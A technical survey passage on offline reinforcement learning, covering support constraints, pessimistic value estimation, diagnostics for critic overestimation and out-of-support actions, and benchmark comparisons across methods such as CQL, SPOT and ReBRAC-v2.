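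Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, object that BCQ and BEAR can accept an action that has very little data behind it. Suppose a robot arm once ended up in an awkward position and the operator got it out with a lucky jerk. The jerk is the only action logged in that state, so it passes any test on $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, even though it is a single transition out of perhaps a million.

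Their filter applies the threshold to the state and action together. Let $\hat\mu(s,a)$ be the estimated share or density of a pair in the log. The backup becomes

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{1}\big(\hat\mu(s',a')\ge b\big)\,Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The filter assigns a value of 0 to any state-action pair below the threshold $b$. This is the most pessimistic estimate possible because the analysis assumes that values are never negative. In a task with negative returns, a value of 0 could make an unlogged action attractive, so the filter would need to assign the lowest possible return instead, as DOSER does.

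Liu and colleagues first tested the filter on two small problems, with 100 runs for each log size. On one problem, simplified versions of BCQ and BEAR often failed because they used values from rarely visited states. On the other, some earlier methods did worse as the log grew, because it began to include rare events but too few of them to estimate their values well. Only very large logs corrected this. These methods included SPIBB, which follows an estimate of the behavior policy wherever data are scarce. The filter found the best policy in both problems once the log covered that policy.

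The paper's theorem compares the learned policy with every policy that rarely leaves the region above the threshold, and it requires no assumption about how well the data cover other policies. However, the bound multiplies the error of the density estimate by $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma=0.99$, and learned densities can be very inaccurate. Liu and colleagues suggest setting $b=n_0/n$ for a log of $n$ transitions, where $n_0$ is the number of samples required for a reliable estimate. The main error term in the theorem then shrinks only if $n_0$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, so the theorem does not justify using a fixed count, such as five, for large logs.

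In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the filter beat both imitation and unprotected Q-learning at every level of randomness in the data. Each method used its best threshold from a short list. For Hopper, Liu and colleagues added a test on states to an unchanged BCQ. A second autoencoder estimated how common each state was, and the backup ignored next states below the 2nd percentile. BCQ alone learned a good policy and then lost it, while BCQ with the state test kept its performance. This is direct evidence that a constraint on actions alone can be too weak, although it comes from one dataset and five seeds.

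### The guarantee under partial coverage

Theories of offline reinforcement learning used to assume that the log covers every policy the algorithm might consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how pessimism relaxes this assumption to *single-policy coverage*, under which the learned policy can compete with any policy that the log covers well.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a result of this kind by separating two sources of regret. *Intrinsic uncertainty* comes from having too little data on the best policy, and no algorithm can remove it. *Spurious correlation* is the paper's name for the bias toward lucky estimates, as in the 1,000-action example. This bias arises because the algorithm uses the same data to estimate values and to choose among them.

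Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last of $H$ steps and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimated value. If, with high probability, every penalty is at least as large as the error of the corresponding backup, the regret is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is taken along the best policy's path, so penalties elsewhere don't matter. In the three-action example, if A is the best action, the lower-bound rule loses at most about 0.09, even if the log also contains a thousand barely tested actions. If B is the best, the limit is 0.86 when B has been logged 10 times and 0.27 when it has been logged 100 times. Strictly, the bounds need to be slightly wider so that all of them hold at once. A support constraint with a threshold of five logged samples has no such guarantee, because it gives an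 action like B a penalty of zero, which is smaller than the likely error.

The result also allows something that a support constraint rules out. Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features $\phi(s,a)$:

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\beta\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\mathcal D}\phi\,\phi^{\top}.$$

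Here $\beta$ is a scale factor. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the square root is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for a pair logged $n$ times, so the penalty depends on counts. If pairs share features, an untried action can have a small penalty because data on other actions also tell us about it. Mao and colleagues call support constraints the least restrictive kind because nobody can reliably assess actions outside the support, but in a linear problem such actions can sometimes be assessed reliably.

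The guarantee then depends on the features being right. Suppose operators pass the bottle 500 times at a velocity of −0.6 and 500 times at 0.6, and the features are a constant and the velocity. The penalty is $0.045\beta$ for either pass but only $0.032\beta$ for driving straight into the bottle, because a linear fit to two groups of points has the least uncertainty halfway between them. This would be correct if the value were linear in velocity, but the bottle in the middle makes it nonlinear, so a support constraint would be the better protection.

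For linear problems, Jin and colleagues prove that the regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ with $K$ logged episodes if the log covers the best policy's path. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that the learned policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

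### When a critic penalty acts like a density constraint

Pessimism in the critic can also reintroduce a dependence on how often actions appear in the logged data. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist et al., 2023) compares CQL-style penalties with *one-step* methods. A one-step method estimates the value of the behavior policy, $Q^{\beta}$, and improves on that policy once, with a KL penalty for deviating from it. Methods that penalize the critic improve the policy over many rounds, so the two approaches look quite different.

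The proof uses a variant of CQL that trains the critic with a cross-entropy loss and applies the penalty to $\log(Q+1)$. With a penalty weight of 1, each round sets the critic to

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)\,\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $y$ is the backup target. The next target averages these values over the actions of the learned policy:

$$\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')=\sum_{a'}\pi_\beta(a'\mid s')\,y(s',a').$$

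The learned policy cancels out, so the targets converge to $Q^{\beta}$, the value of following the operators. An actor that maximizes the logarithm of this critic therefore maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log Q^{\beta}(s,a)+\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

which is a one-step objective with a KL penalty. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\beta}(s,a)$. In the three-action example, it takes B only 1.4 percent of the time with 10 logs and 12 percent with 100, when the lower bound has already switched to B completely. The theorem assumes that the policy stays within the support, so it has nothing to say about C.

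The result holds for finite problems with exact backups. In a 5-by-5 grid that met these conditions, the two methods learned almost identical action probabilities. Ordinary CQL doesn't meet them, but it behaved like the one-step method in some tests. In most of 100 random grids, when CQL didn't choose the best action, it agreed with the one-step method much more often than chance would predict. In a grid designed to mislead the one-step method, the two were most alike at a moderate penalty weight of 10 and less alike when the penalty was very strong.

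Eysenbach and colleagues then ran tuned versions of CQL and the one-step method on four D4RL datasets. CQL has no explicit penalty on the actor, but its actions still moved closer to the logged ones during training. On the medium-replay data, they later began to move away again. The one-step method kept its actions about three times closer in squared error. Its value estimates were below the actual returns on all four datasets, while CQL's were too high on two, despite CQL's lower-bound theorem. The settings that give good returns may be too weak for the theorem to apply. The similarity between the methods is also limited, since multi-step methods do clearly better on some tasks.

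### Problems where optimism wins

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether theory favors pessimism at all. They study a single decision among $k$ actions, each with at least one logged trial, and rank the actions by

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $c$ gives a lower bound, zero gives plain maximization, and a positive $c$ gives an upper bound, which favors actions with little data. Every choice of $c$ within the usual confidence range is provably *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that its regret on the worst possible problem is about as small as any algorithm could achieve. That regret is of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the count of the least-tried action. In the worst case, the logged data are not enough to determine whether that action is the best or the worst.

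The rules perform very differently on particular problems. The lower-bound rule does well whenever the log covers at least one good action thoroughly. The upper-bound rule does well when the log covers all the bad actions thoroughly, because any action that is still uncertain is then a good one. In simulations with 100 actions, the lower-bound rule did better when operators mostly took a good action and occasionally tried others, and the upper-bound rule did better when they had hardly tried the good actions.

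To compare how common these situations are, Xiao and colleagues imagine that $m$ randomly chosen actions have unlimited data and the rest have one trial each. The regret bound for pessimism is then smaller than the one for optimism with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

The formula gives 50 percent for two actions and 99.6 percent for ten actions when five are well covered. It compares upper bounds on regret, so it doesn't prove that pessimism performs better that often.

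Jin and colleagues call their learned policy the best effort among all policies for a given log. Xiao and colleagues object that any algorithm that is optimal on one problem must do arbitrarily worse than an optimal strategy on some other problem. Xiao and colleagues can justify pessimism only with a different criterion, which weights the regret on each problem by how hard it is to predict the value of the best action. Under that criterion, a large loss is excusable when the log contains little information about the best action, and pessimism loses most in those same cases.

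The case for pessimism therefore depends partly on what logs usually contain. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, so an uncertain policy is probably a bad one. Operators who try to do a task well also tend to repeat what works, so the log covers at least one decent action well. But a log of deliberate fault tests could contain thousands of trials of harmful actions and few of anything else. Both a lower bound and a support constraint would then favor the harmful actions.

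## Measuring out-of-support choices and overestimation

An agent's return doesn't show how often it picks actions outside the dataset's support or how much its critic overestimates the values of those actions, so each needs its own measurement. Some of these measurements require trial runs, and others need only the log and the trained networks.

### Comparing values with returns

The most direct test of a critic is to run the policy and see what it earns. It needs a simulator, or a robot whose operators can afford some failures. The tester puts the environment into a logged state, takes one chosen action, follows the policy to the end of the episode and adds up the discounted rewards. The average over many runs, $\hat G(s,a)$, estimates the true value, so the overestimate is

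$$Q(s,a)-\hat G(s,a).$$

Suppose a tester makes 64 runs for each of 128 state-action pairs, and each run has a 50% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0. The average return for each pair then has a standard error of about 0.06, which is precise enough to detect an overestimate of 0.3 for a single pair, but not one of 0.05. The average gap between estimated and measured returns across all 128 pairs has a standard error below 0.01.

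Tests of the critic should include the policy's own actions as well as logged ones, because training fits the critic to the logged actions, while the policy chooses its actions for their high value estimates. Testing several actions in the same state also helps, since it shows whether the critic ranks them correctly.

Comparing a critic's estimates with undiscounted returns can hide overestimation. A HalfCheetah return of 5,600 over 1,000 steps averages 5.6 per step, which is worth only about 560 at a discount factor of 0.99. A critic estimate of 2,000 is therefore much too high, although it looks low next to the undiscounted return. Stopping the runs early also distorts the comparison, because a 200-step run can leave out up to 13 percent of the largest possible discounted value.

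Few physical robots can return to an arbitrary logged state. Runs from ordinary starting positions are easier, but they test the critic only in the states the policy reaches. They also carry the risks offline training was meant to avoid.

### The reward ceiling

Some overestimates are obvious without a trial. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}\ge 0$, no return can exceed

$$r_{\max}\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

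If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so any higher value from the critic is an overestimate. To check for this, the tester evaluates the critic on logged states, with both the logged actions and the policy's actions, and records the highest value.

This test comes from online learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) reports values beyond 100 in 61 percent of plain Q-learning runs on 57 Atari games with rewards between −1 and 1. Values often passed a million and later fell back below 100. A check at the end of training would have missed these spikes, so it is better to record the maximum over the whole run. The Atari agents were collecting new data as they trained, which may have helped their values recover.

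Knowing the task often allows a lower ceiling. The robot arm earns 1 once, for the grasp that ends the attempt, so none of its values can exceed 1. If the gripper is at least ten steps from the cup, the limit is about 0.90. The jammed arm's false value of 9.9 is below the general ceiling of 100 but above both of these. In the goal-reaching tasks that Lin and colleagues used, the reward is −1 until the agent reaches the goal and 0 there, so every positive value is wrong. The calculation has to use the rewards the critic trained on, after any rescaling. Some versions of soft actor-critic also add a bonus for randomness to the targets, which raises the ceiling.

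The log can supply a stricter limit. In *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train critics that predict a whole distribution of returns and propose a diagnostic for unsupported probability in that distribution. A simple check of this kind measures how much of the predicted distribution lies above the 95th percentile of logged returns. A good policy may exceed that percentile by joining the best parts of different episodes, so a high figure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error.

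Passing a ceiling test proves little. An action worth 5 with an estimate of 60 is far below the limit of 100.

### Warning signs in the training curves

Another set of offline checks follows the critic during training. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, designed theirs mainly for CQL. They wanted to compare training runs without estimating returns from the log, because earlier studies had found such estimates unreliable. Their workflow uses three curves:

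- The average Q-value of the logged actions.
- The backup error, which is the difference between the critic's estimates and their targets on logged transitions.
- The CQL penalty term, which is the average value of the high-valued actions that CQL samples minus the average value of logged actions.

A large positive penalty term indicates overestimation because the critic still assigns higher values to its sampled actions than to the logged ones. Kumar and colleagues advise trying a more expressive network first. If the term stays high, they raise the penalty weight until the term ends below zero.

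If the average Q-value rises and then falls, the penalty is probably pulling the policy back toward the operators' behavior. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a version of CQL with a separate value for each state and action, this average can't fall while it is below the value implied by the log's average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[r]/(1-\gamma)$. They therefore choose a policy from around the peak. On a real robot arm that picked up and placed objects, the policy saved just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, and three later ones succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. Nine trials are too few to compare any two of these policies with confidence, but the success rate did decline after the peak, as predicted.

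Dividing the backup error by $1-\gamma$ gives a rough estimate of the total error in the values. In a simulated task with 10 or more types of object, the backup error was between 1 and 2. Over a horizon of 30 steps, that implies a total error of 30 to 60, while the true values of two policies could differ by at most 30. If the curve shows the squared error, as the loss does, taking the square root first gives a total error of 30 to 42, which is still at least as large as the maximum difference between policies. On two tasks with another real robot, a deeper policy network reduced the backup error, and successes rose from 0 of 12 trials on each task to 9 on one and 8 on the other.

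A low backup error is less informative. The jammed arm's critic fits every logged transition exactly and is still wrong by 9.9.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refines the backup check by grouping states with similar predicted values and comparing each group's average prediction with its average backup. This can reveal, for example, that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low, even if the overall average is right. But the backup for a new policy requires logged examples of its actions, so this check can't assess the value of an unlogged action.

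Yue and colleagues show that when values diverge under Adam, a standard training algorithm, the overall size of the network's weights grows linearly with the number of training steps. The values grow as the number of steps raised to the power of the number of layers, so doubling the steps multiplies a three-layer critic's values by about eight. The policy's preferred actions also drift to the limits of their range. If few motor commands in the log are at −1 or 1, a rising share of such commands from the policy is another warning sign.

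These curves need monitoring even when training includes a constraint. In a large AntMaze task, Diffusion-QL with a weak imitation term first reached a decent score, but then its value estimates diverged and the score fell to zero.

### The density of the policy's actions

The training curves describe the critic, while a support measure describes the policy's choices. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures these by the density of each chosen action under a behavior model:

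$$\log\hat\pi_\beta\big(\pi(s)\mid s\big),\qquad s\sim\mathcal D.$$

The tester samples logged states, finds the policy's action in each, and computes each action's log density. The summary figure is the 5th percentile of these log densities, which is roughly the 50th lowest when there are 1,000 states.

A low percentile shows bad choices that an average can hide. The actor that met SPOT's average constraint despite choosing an action of density $10^{-14}$ in one state out of ten would have a 5th-percentile log density of −32. If the bad choices occurred in only 4 percent of states, which could mean 40 in a 1,000-step episode, the 5th percentile would be 1.25, the same as with no bad choices.

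Density depends on the units of the actions and on how varied behavior is in each state, so the figure is meaningful only when compared with the same percentile for logged actions. A higher score doesn't mean a policy is better, because a policy that always takes the most common action will score higher than the operators.

The SPOT paper measures constraint strength by this percentile and plots it against return. The plot covers imitation, BCQ, BEAR, PLAS, TD3+BC and SPOT on D4RL's medium and medium-replay data, with several settings of each offline method. SPOT's penalty weight ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, and BEAR's MMD limit ranged from 0.02 to 0.1. SPOT generally had the highest return at a given constraint strength.

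BEAR had poor returns and only a loose constraint, even though its training objective limits the MMD. The BRAC study likewise found that BEAR almost never met its own limit. The SPOT paper's plot omits the BEAR runs that failed even after restarts with new seeds, so BEAR's overall results were worse than the plot shows.

### The share of actions outside a conformal region

Lin and colleagues measured drift by the share of actions that fall outside a region of typical behavior. They use *conformal* calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples so that a chosen share of new examples should fall inside. The procedure for a given state is:

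1. Train an actor to clone the logged behavior, and draw 1,000 actions from it.
2. Project the first 500 onto a plane that captures as much of their variation as possible, and fit a smooth density there.
3. Rank the other 500 by that density, from highest to lowest. The 476th sets the threshold, because 95 percent of 501 rounds up to 476.
4. Count how many of the trained policy's actions fall below the threshold.

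They applied this to three diffusion policies in a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball. All three started from the same weights, and two were trained with guidance from a critic added to the cloning loss.

| Training | Actions outside the region |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | 6.8% |
| Cloning and advantage weighting | 31.3% |
| Cloning and value maximization | 16.8% |

The critics also favored the outside actions, which had higher estimated advantages under advantage weighting and higher-ranked Q-values under value maximization. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic pulls the actor away from the logged behavior. These figures aren't a general ranking of the two methods, because the weight of the added term and the critic's normalization also differed.

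The measure's main weakness is that it plots actions on a plane. The robot has eight motors, so an action can look ordinary in the two plotted directions but be unusual in the other six. Lin and colleagues say that the measure is not a formal test of whether an action is out of distribution in the environment.

### Support and success in the CQL sweep

Lin and colleagues used the same measure to study the effect of a stronger penalty. They trained CQL with different penalty weights on a task with two cubes, then measured the share of out-of-support actions in 32 states from the middle of logged episodes. They repeated this measurement five times with new states.

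As the penalty weight increased, the share of outside actions fell at first and success improved. The share was lowest at a weight of 2, but success peaked at 10. Above 10, success declined and the share fell no further. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers values broadly and makes the critic worse at distinguishing good actions from bad ones.

Choosing the weight with the fewest out-of-support actions would therefore have missed the best policy. The exact weights may not carry over to other settings, since the sweep covers one task and one evaluation seed. The support measure also uses only states from the log, while success depends on every state the policy reaches, including those where an early mistake has moved a cube somewhere unusual.

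### Distances to logged actions

Measuring how far a policy's actions are from the logged ones doesn't require a behavior model. An and colleagues took logged states from the medium datasets and computed the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action. They plotted histograms of these distances for EDAC, SAC-N, CQL, ordinary soft actor-critic and a random policy.

The random policy gives a reference point for large distances, and the spread of the logged actions gives a lower one. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this spread by dividing the states into small cells and averaging the distances between logged actions in the same cell. These distances were small for expert data in Hopper and a pendulum task, so a distance that is ordinary for varied data can be a warning sign for expert data.

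The shape of the histogram matters more than its average. In the wide-box example, the collision has a lower average squared distance than a clean pass, but their histograms differ. Passing on the right gives peaks near 0 and 2.6, while the collision gives a single peak near 0.64 and almost nothing close to 0. A policy whose histogram has no small distances is choosing actions unlike any operator's.

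### When one model both trains and judges

The SPOT paper estimates density with the same CVAE that SPOT uses in training, but draws 500 latent codes per action instead of one. SPOT's actor was trained to find actions to which this model assigns high density, so where the model is wrong, SPOT can get high density estimates for unsupported actions. The other methods in the plot don't have this advantage. The returns in the plot are unaffected because they come from the simulator, but the comparison at equal constraint strength depends on this model.

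The conformal measure has a milder form of the problem. Its region comes from a cloned actor, so cloning will score close to 5 percent whether or not the clone matches the data well. If the clone steers into the gap between two routes, the region may include that gap, in which case a policy that does the same will pass.

A safer design uses a different type of model as the judge and fits it on episodes that training never used. The data should be split by whole episodes because neighboring transitions are nearly identical. For values, the equivalent rule is that a policy should not be judged with its own critic. Wanjari broke this rule in the sepsis study.

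### False alarms and harmless alarms

A region that holds 95 percent of cloned actions will flag about 5 percent of them, or 50 in a 1,000-step episode. With only 500 actions for calibration, the true rate will usually be between 3 and 7 percent, so the 6.8 percent for cloning is not a sign of drift.

The other two results need the same correction. If a share $x$ of a policy's actions has drifted outside the region and the rest behave like cloned actions, then

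$$x=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0},$$

where $f$ is the observed share outside and $f_0$ is the share for cloning. This gives about 26 percent for advantage weighting and 11 percent for value maximization. On these assumptions, more than a third of the flagged actions under value maximization are ordinary behavior. If the region catches only 60 percent of drifted actions, the estimates of $x$ rise to 46 and 19 percent.

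An action outside the region may still be in the log. If the clone is accurate, about 5 percent of the operators' own actions lie outside the region. If these were the better actions and advantage weighting gave them 8.7 times the weight of the others, they would make up 31.3 percent of the weighted data. The policy could then reproduce the measured result without taking any unlogged actions. The weights in this test could go as high as 20.

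A truly unlogged action doesn't have to be overestimated either, since extrapolation error isn't necessarily positive, as *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* points out. In An and colleagues' histograms, the actions of EDAC and SAC-N ranged further from the logged actions than CQL's did, yet both methods scored higher than CQL on all three medium datasets. On Hopper, EDAC scored 101.6 and SAC-N scored 100.3, compared with 61.9 for CQL.

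A separate measurement, combining a support measure with trial runs, tests whether the critic overestimates flagged actions. The tester samples flagged and unflagged actions and computes the average overestimate for each group. If the averages are similar, the detector is finding unusual actions but not the critic's errors.

### An order of checks

The checks that need no trials come first:

1. Work out the tightest reward ceiling the task allows, and record the highest Q-value throughout training. If values exceed the ceiling, repair the critic before measuring anything else.
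2. Inspect the backup error, the average Q-value of logged actions, the size of the weights and the share of commands at their limits. For CQL, add the penalty term.
3. Set aside some logged episodes, fit a separate behavior model to the rest, and find how often it flags the actions in the held-out episodes. This is the false-alarm rate.
4. Apply the same model and threshold to the policy's actions, and look at the states with the lowest densities as well as the overall share.
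5. If trials are possible, compare values with returns, separately for flagged and unflagged actions.

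## Whether the constraints keep agents within their competence

A support constraint works as intended if the agent takes fewer unsupported actions and fails less often as a result. This causal link is the hardest part to establish. Suppose testers run the arm 200 times, and it fails in 30 of the 60 runs that contain a flagged action and in 14 of the other 140. The flagged actions may cause the failures, but an awkwardly placed bottle could also cause both the flagged actions and the failures. A better test repeats the runs from the same starting positions, replaces each flagged action with one from the behavior model, and checks whether the arm fails less often.

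Benchmark results usually include only returns. Lin and colleagues also measured support in their CQL experiment, and the penalty weight with the fewest unsupported actions was not the most successful.

### Benchmark scores since 2022

In 2022, *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported a total score of 773.0 for SPOT on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 698.5 for CQL. SPOT led by 82 points on the medium and medium-replay data but trailed by about 8 on the medium-expert data. On the six AntMaze datasets, SPOT scored 359.6 and IQL scored 392.4, with one dataset accounting for three-quarters of the difference.

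The method in *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) has the strongest recent scores, and it doesn't try to detect unlogged actions. Its actor is a normalizing flow. Training raises the likelihood of logged actions and pulls the actor's own actions toward them, using both squared and absolute distance. The method drops ReBRAC's penalty from the critic's target, which uses the plain average of four critics. Only the actor's objective and the choice of action at test time remain pessimistic, and both use the lowest of the four estimates.

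| Average score | IQL | ReBRAC | Flow Actor-Critic | ReBRAC-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench (50 tasks) | 23.4 | 31.0 | 50.2 | 74.8 |
| OGBench, two cubes (5 of the 50) | 6.4 | 12.2 | 26.0 | 8.3 |
| D4RL AntMaze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| D4RL simulated hand (8 datasets) | 21.4 | 26.6 | 21.9 | 33.6 |

Chae and colleagues' Flow Actor-Critic penalizes low-density actions in the critic. Its scores here come from Tarasov and Katzschmann, who reran the released code and evaluated only the final checkpoint.

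ReBRAC-v2 also has different networks, a different optimizer and a different training schedule, so the comparison doesn't show that detection is useless. ReBRAC-v2's ablations show how much the pull toward logged actions matters. On six tasks, the full method averaged 63.7, compared with 57.7 with only the distance terms and 18.7 with only the likelihood term. Each version was tuned separately. Every version kept at least one term, so the tests don't show what happens without any constraint.

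Tarasov and Katzschmann chose the design by comparing the simulator returns of about 600 trial settings, which an offline user couldn't do. The method still led on 40 tasks not used for tuning, scoring 74.1 against 54.2 for the next best method, although those tasks share environments and datasets with the tuning tasks.

They have no firm explanation for the poor result with two cubes. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports scores of 97, 82, 93 and 25 on four of those five tasks, but it uses the best checkpoint of each run, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

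### Scores and support

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans et al., 2024) compares three ways of turning the same critic into a policy. The first, advantage-weighted regression, is a form of weighted imitation. The second samples candidate actions from a behavior model and picks the one the critic values most. The third, DDPG+BC, uses the critic's gradient to move the policy toward higher-valued actions, with an imitation term to keep it close to the logged actions.

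DDPG+BC did at least about as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. The gap was widest on a simulated walker whose data came from exploratory policies. With IQL's critic, DDPG+BC scored 191 there, compared with 140 for choosing among candidate actions and 99 for weighted imitation.

Park and colleagues give several reasons why DDPG+BC performs better than weighted imitation. Weighted imitation keeps its actions inside the convex hull of the logged ones, while DDPG+BC can extrapolate beyond it. Weighted imitation also learns mostly from a few heavily weighted transitions, so it overfits more easily. In their plots for the walker, the actions from weighted imitation cluster near the center of the range, and those from DDPG+BC spread further out. But exploratory data cover a wide range of actions, so many of the spread-out actions may be well within the support. The plots therefore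 show that DDPG+BC moved away from the average action, but they don't establish that it took actions outside the support of the data.

An and colleagues' EDAC gives more direct evidence that an agent can do better by departing from the logged actions. Its actions ranged further from the logged ones than CQL's and earned higher returns.

Some agents also adjust their actions after training. Park and colleagues propose on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), which shifts each action during deployment:

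$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

OPEX raised returns on many of the eight tasks it was tested on, though its formula doesn't keep actions within the data's support. ReBRAC-v2 uses a more restrained version. It draws 32 candidate actions, moves each toward higher estimated value in two steps of length 0.01, and takes the one with the highest minimum value across its four critics. The total shift of at most 0.02 is harmless over an empty table, but it could cause a scrape at the slot in the rack, where normal velocities span only 0.02. On the six tasks, choosing among eight candidates raised the average score by 14.1 percent over a single sample, while taking four steps without extra candidates raised it by 7.6 percent.

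### The survival instinct

A good return can also depend more on what the log contains than on what the agent learned from the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every logged reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained agents on these false rewards and scored them on the true ones. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 simulated robot-arm tasks.

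On the random and medium Hopper data, two provably pessimistic algorithms generally learned good policies from all three false rewards. In a few cases these policies beat the ones trained on the true reward, and they kept the robot upright longer than the behavior policy did.

The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest logged episodes tend to be the best ones. A pessimistic agent expects a low value wherever the log runs out, and it can avoid such places for a long time only by continuing to hop. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

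$$\max_\pi\; V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big(\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\big)\Big]\le 0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the log, true or false, and $\mu$ is the distribution of logged state-action pairs. The constraint covers the whole trajectory. Imitation doesn't guarantee this, because a series of ordinary actions can end where operators cut their recordings short.

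For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that end an episode before training on false rewards. Falling was therefore outside the data, so pessimistic algorithms penalized it. If those transitions had stayed in the data with a reward of zero, falling would have looked no worse than hopping.

The effect disappeared where the data lacked the bias. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained with false rewards there mostly did no better than imitation. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many ways of staying upright, training with false rewards usually produced worse policies than training with true ones.

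This supports the claim that pessimism keeps agents near the log. It also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because on some datasets staying near the log is enough to do well. Li and colleagues suggest training each algorithm on false rewards as a control, and they measure a dataset's bias by

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^*-J_{\text{worst}},\,0\big)},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return from the three false rewards. If the best return is 100, a worst result of 80 gives a bias of 5, and a worst result of 20 gives 1.25.

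### States the log doesn't contain

Support constraints apply only to states in the log, because training uses no others. SPOT's penalty, for example, averages the density of the actor's actions over logged states. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, describe three ways a deployed agent can reach states outside the log: it may take an unsupported action, the environment may behave randomly, or a disturbance may move it. A support constraint addresses only the first. If a disturbance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving the agent to an unfamiliar state at each step, about 63 percent of 1,000-step episodes will include such a state, even if every action in a logged state is supported.

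In a state outside the training data, the actor's output is an extrapolation, and so is the output of any behavior model used to check it. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) shows a simulated walker, trained with CQL, that is knocked into such a state and falls over within a few dozen steps.

To measure how much this matters, Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks, then let them continue learning online. Throughout, they compared the agents' actions with an expert policy's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and states the agents visited.

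In many of the tasks, online training improved performance while reducing the error only in visited states, not in logged or held-out ones. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already do about as well as they can in familiar states, and that generalization to new states is often the main bottleneck.

The flat curves are weaker evidence for the first conclusion than for the second. Online training supplies new data mainly from the states the agent visits, so there is no strong reason to expect the agent's error in the old states to fall, even if it was large. Distance from one expert can also be misleading, because an agent that passes the box on the left is far from an expert who passes it on the right, though both succeed.

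One remedy is to collect more varied data. On a maze task and a simulated hand, Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while collecting data. Agents generally did better with more noise, even though the logged actions were worse. Li and colleagues warn that more varied data can make agents worse when rewards are unreliable, because the agents have more ways to do the wrong thing while staying within the data's support.

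### Training agents to return to familiar states

Another approach trains the policy to recover. SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, first trains a dynamics model $M$ to predict the next state. It then takes a logged transition from $s$ to $s'$, adds noise to $s$ to get a displaced state $\hat s$, and trains the actor to choose an action there that leads back to $s'$. The actor's loss is

$$-(1-\lambda)\,Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda\, e^{\alpha\,(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\rVert^2.$$

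The exponential gives more weight to transitions that lead to better states. At $\alpha=5$, a transition that raises the value by 0.2 counts about 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. Without noise, the same term discourages unsupported actions in logged states, where Mao and colleagues prove that its ideal solution stays inside the behavior policy's support.

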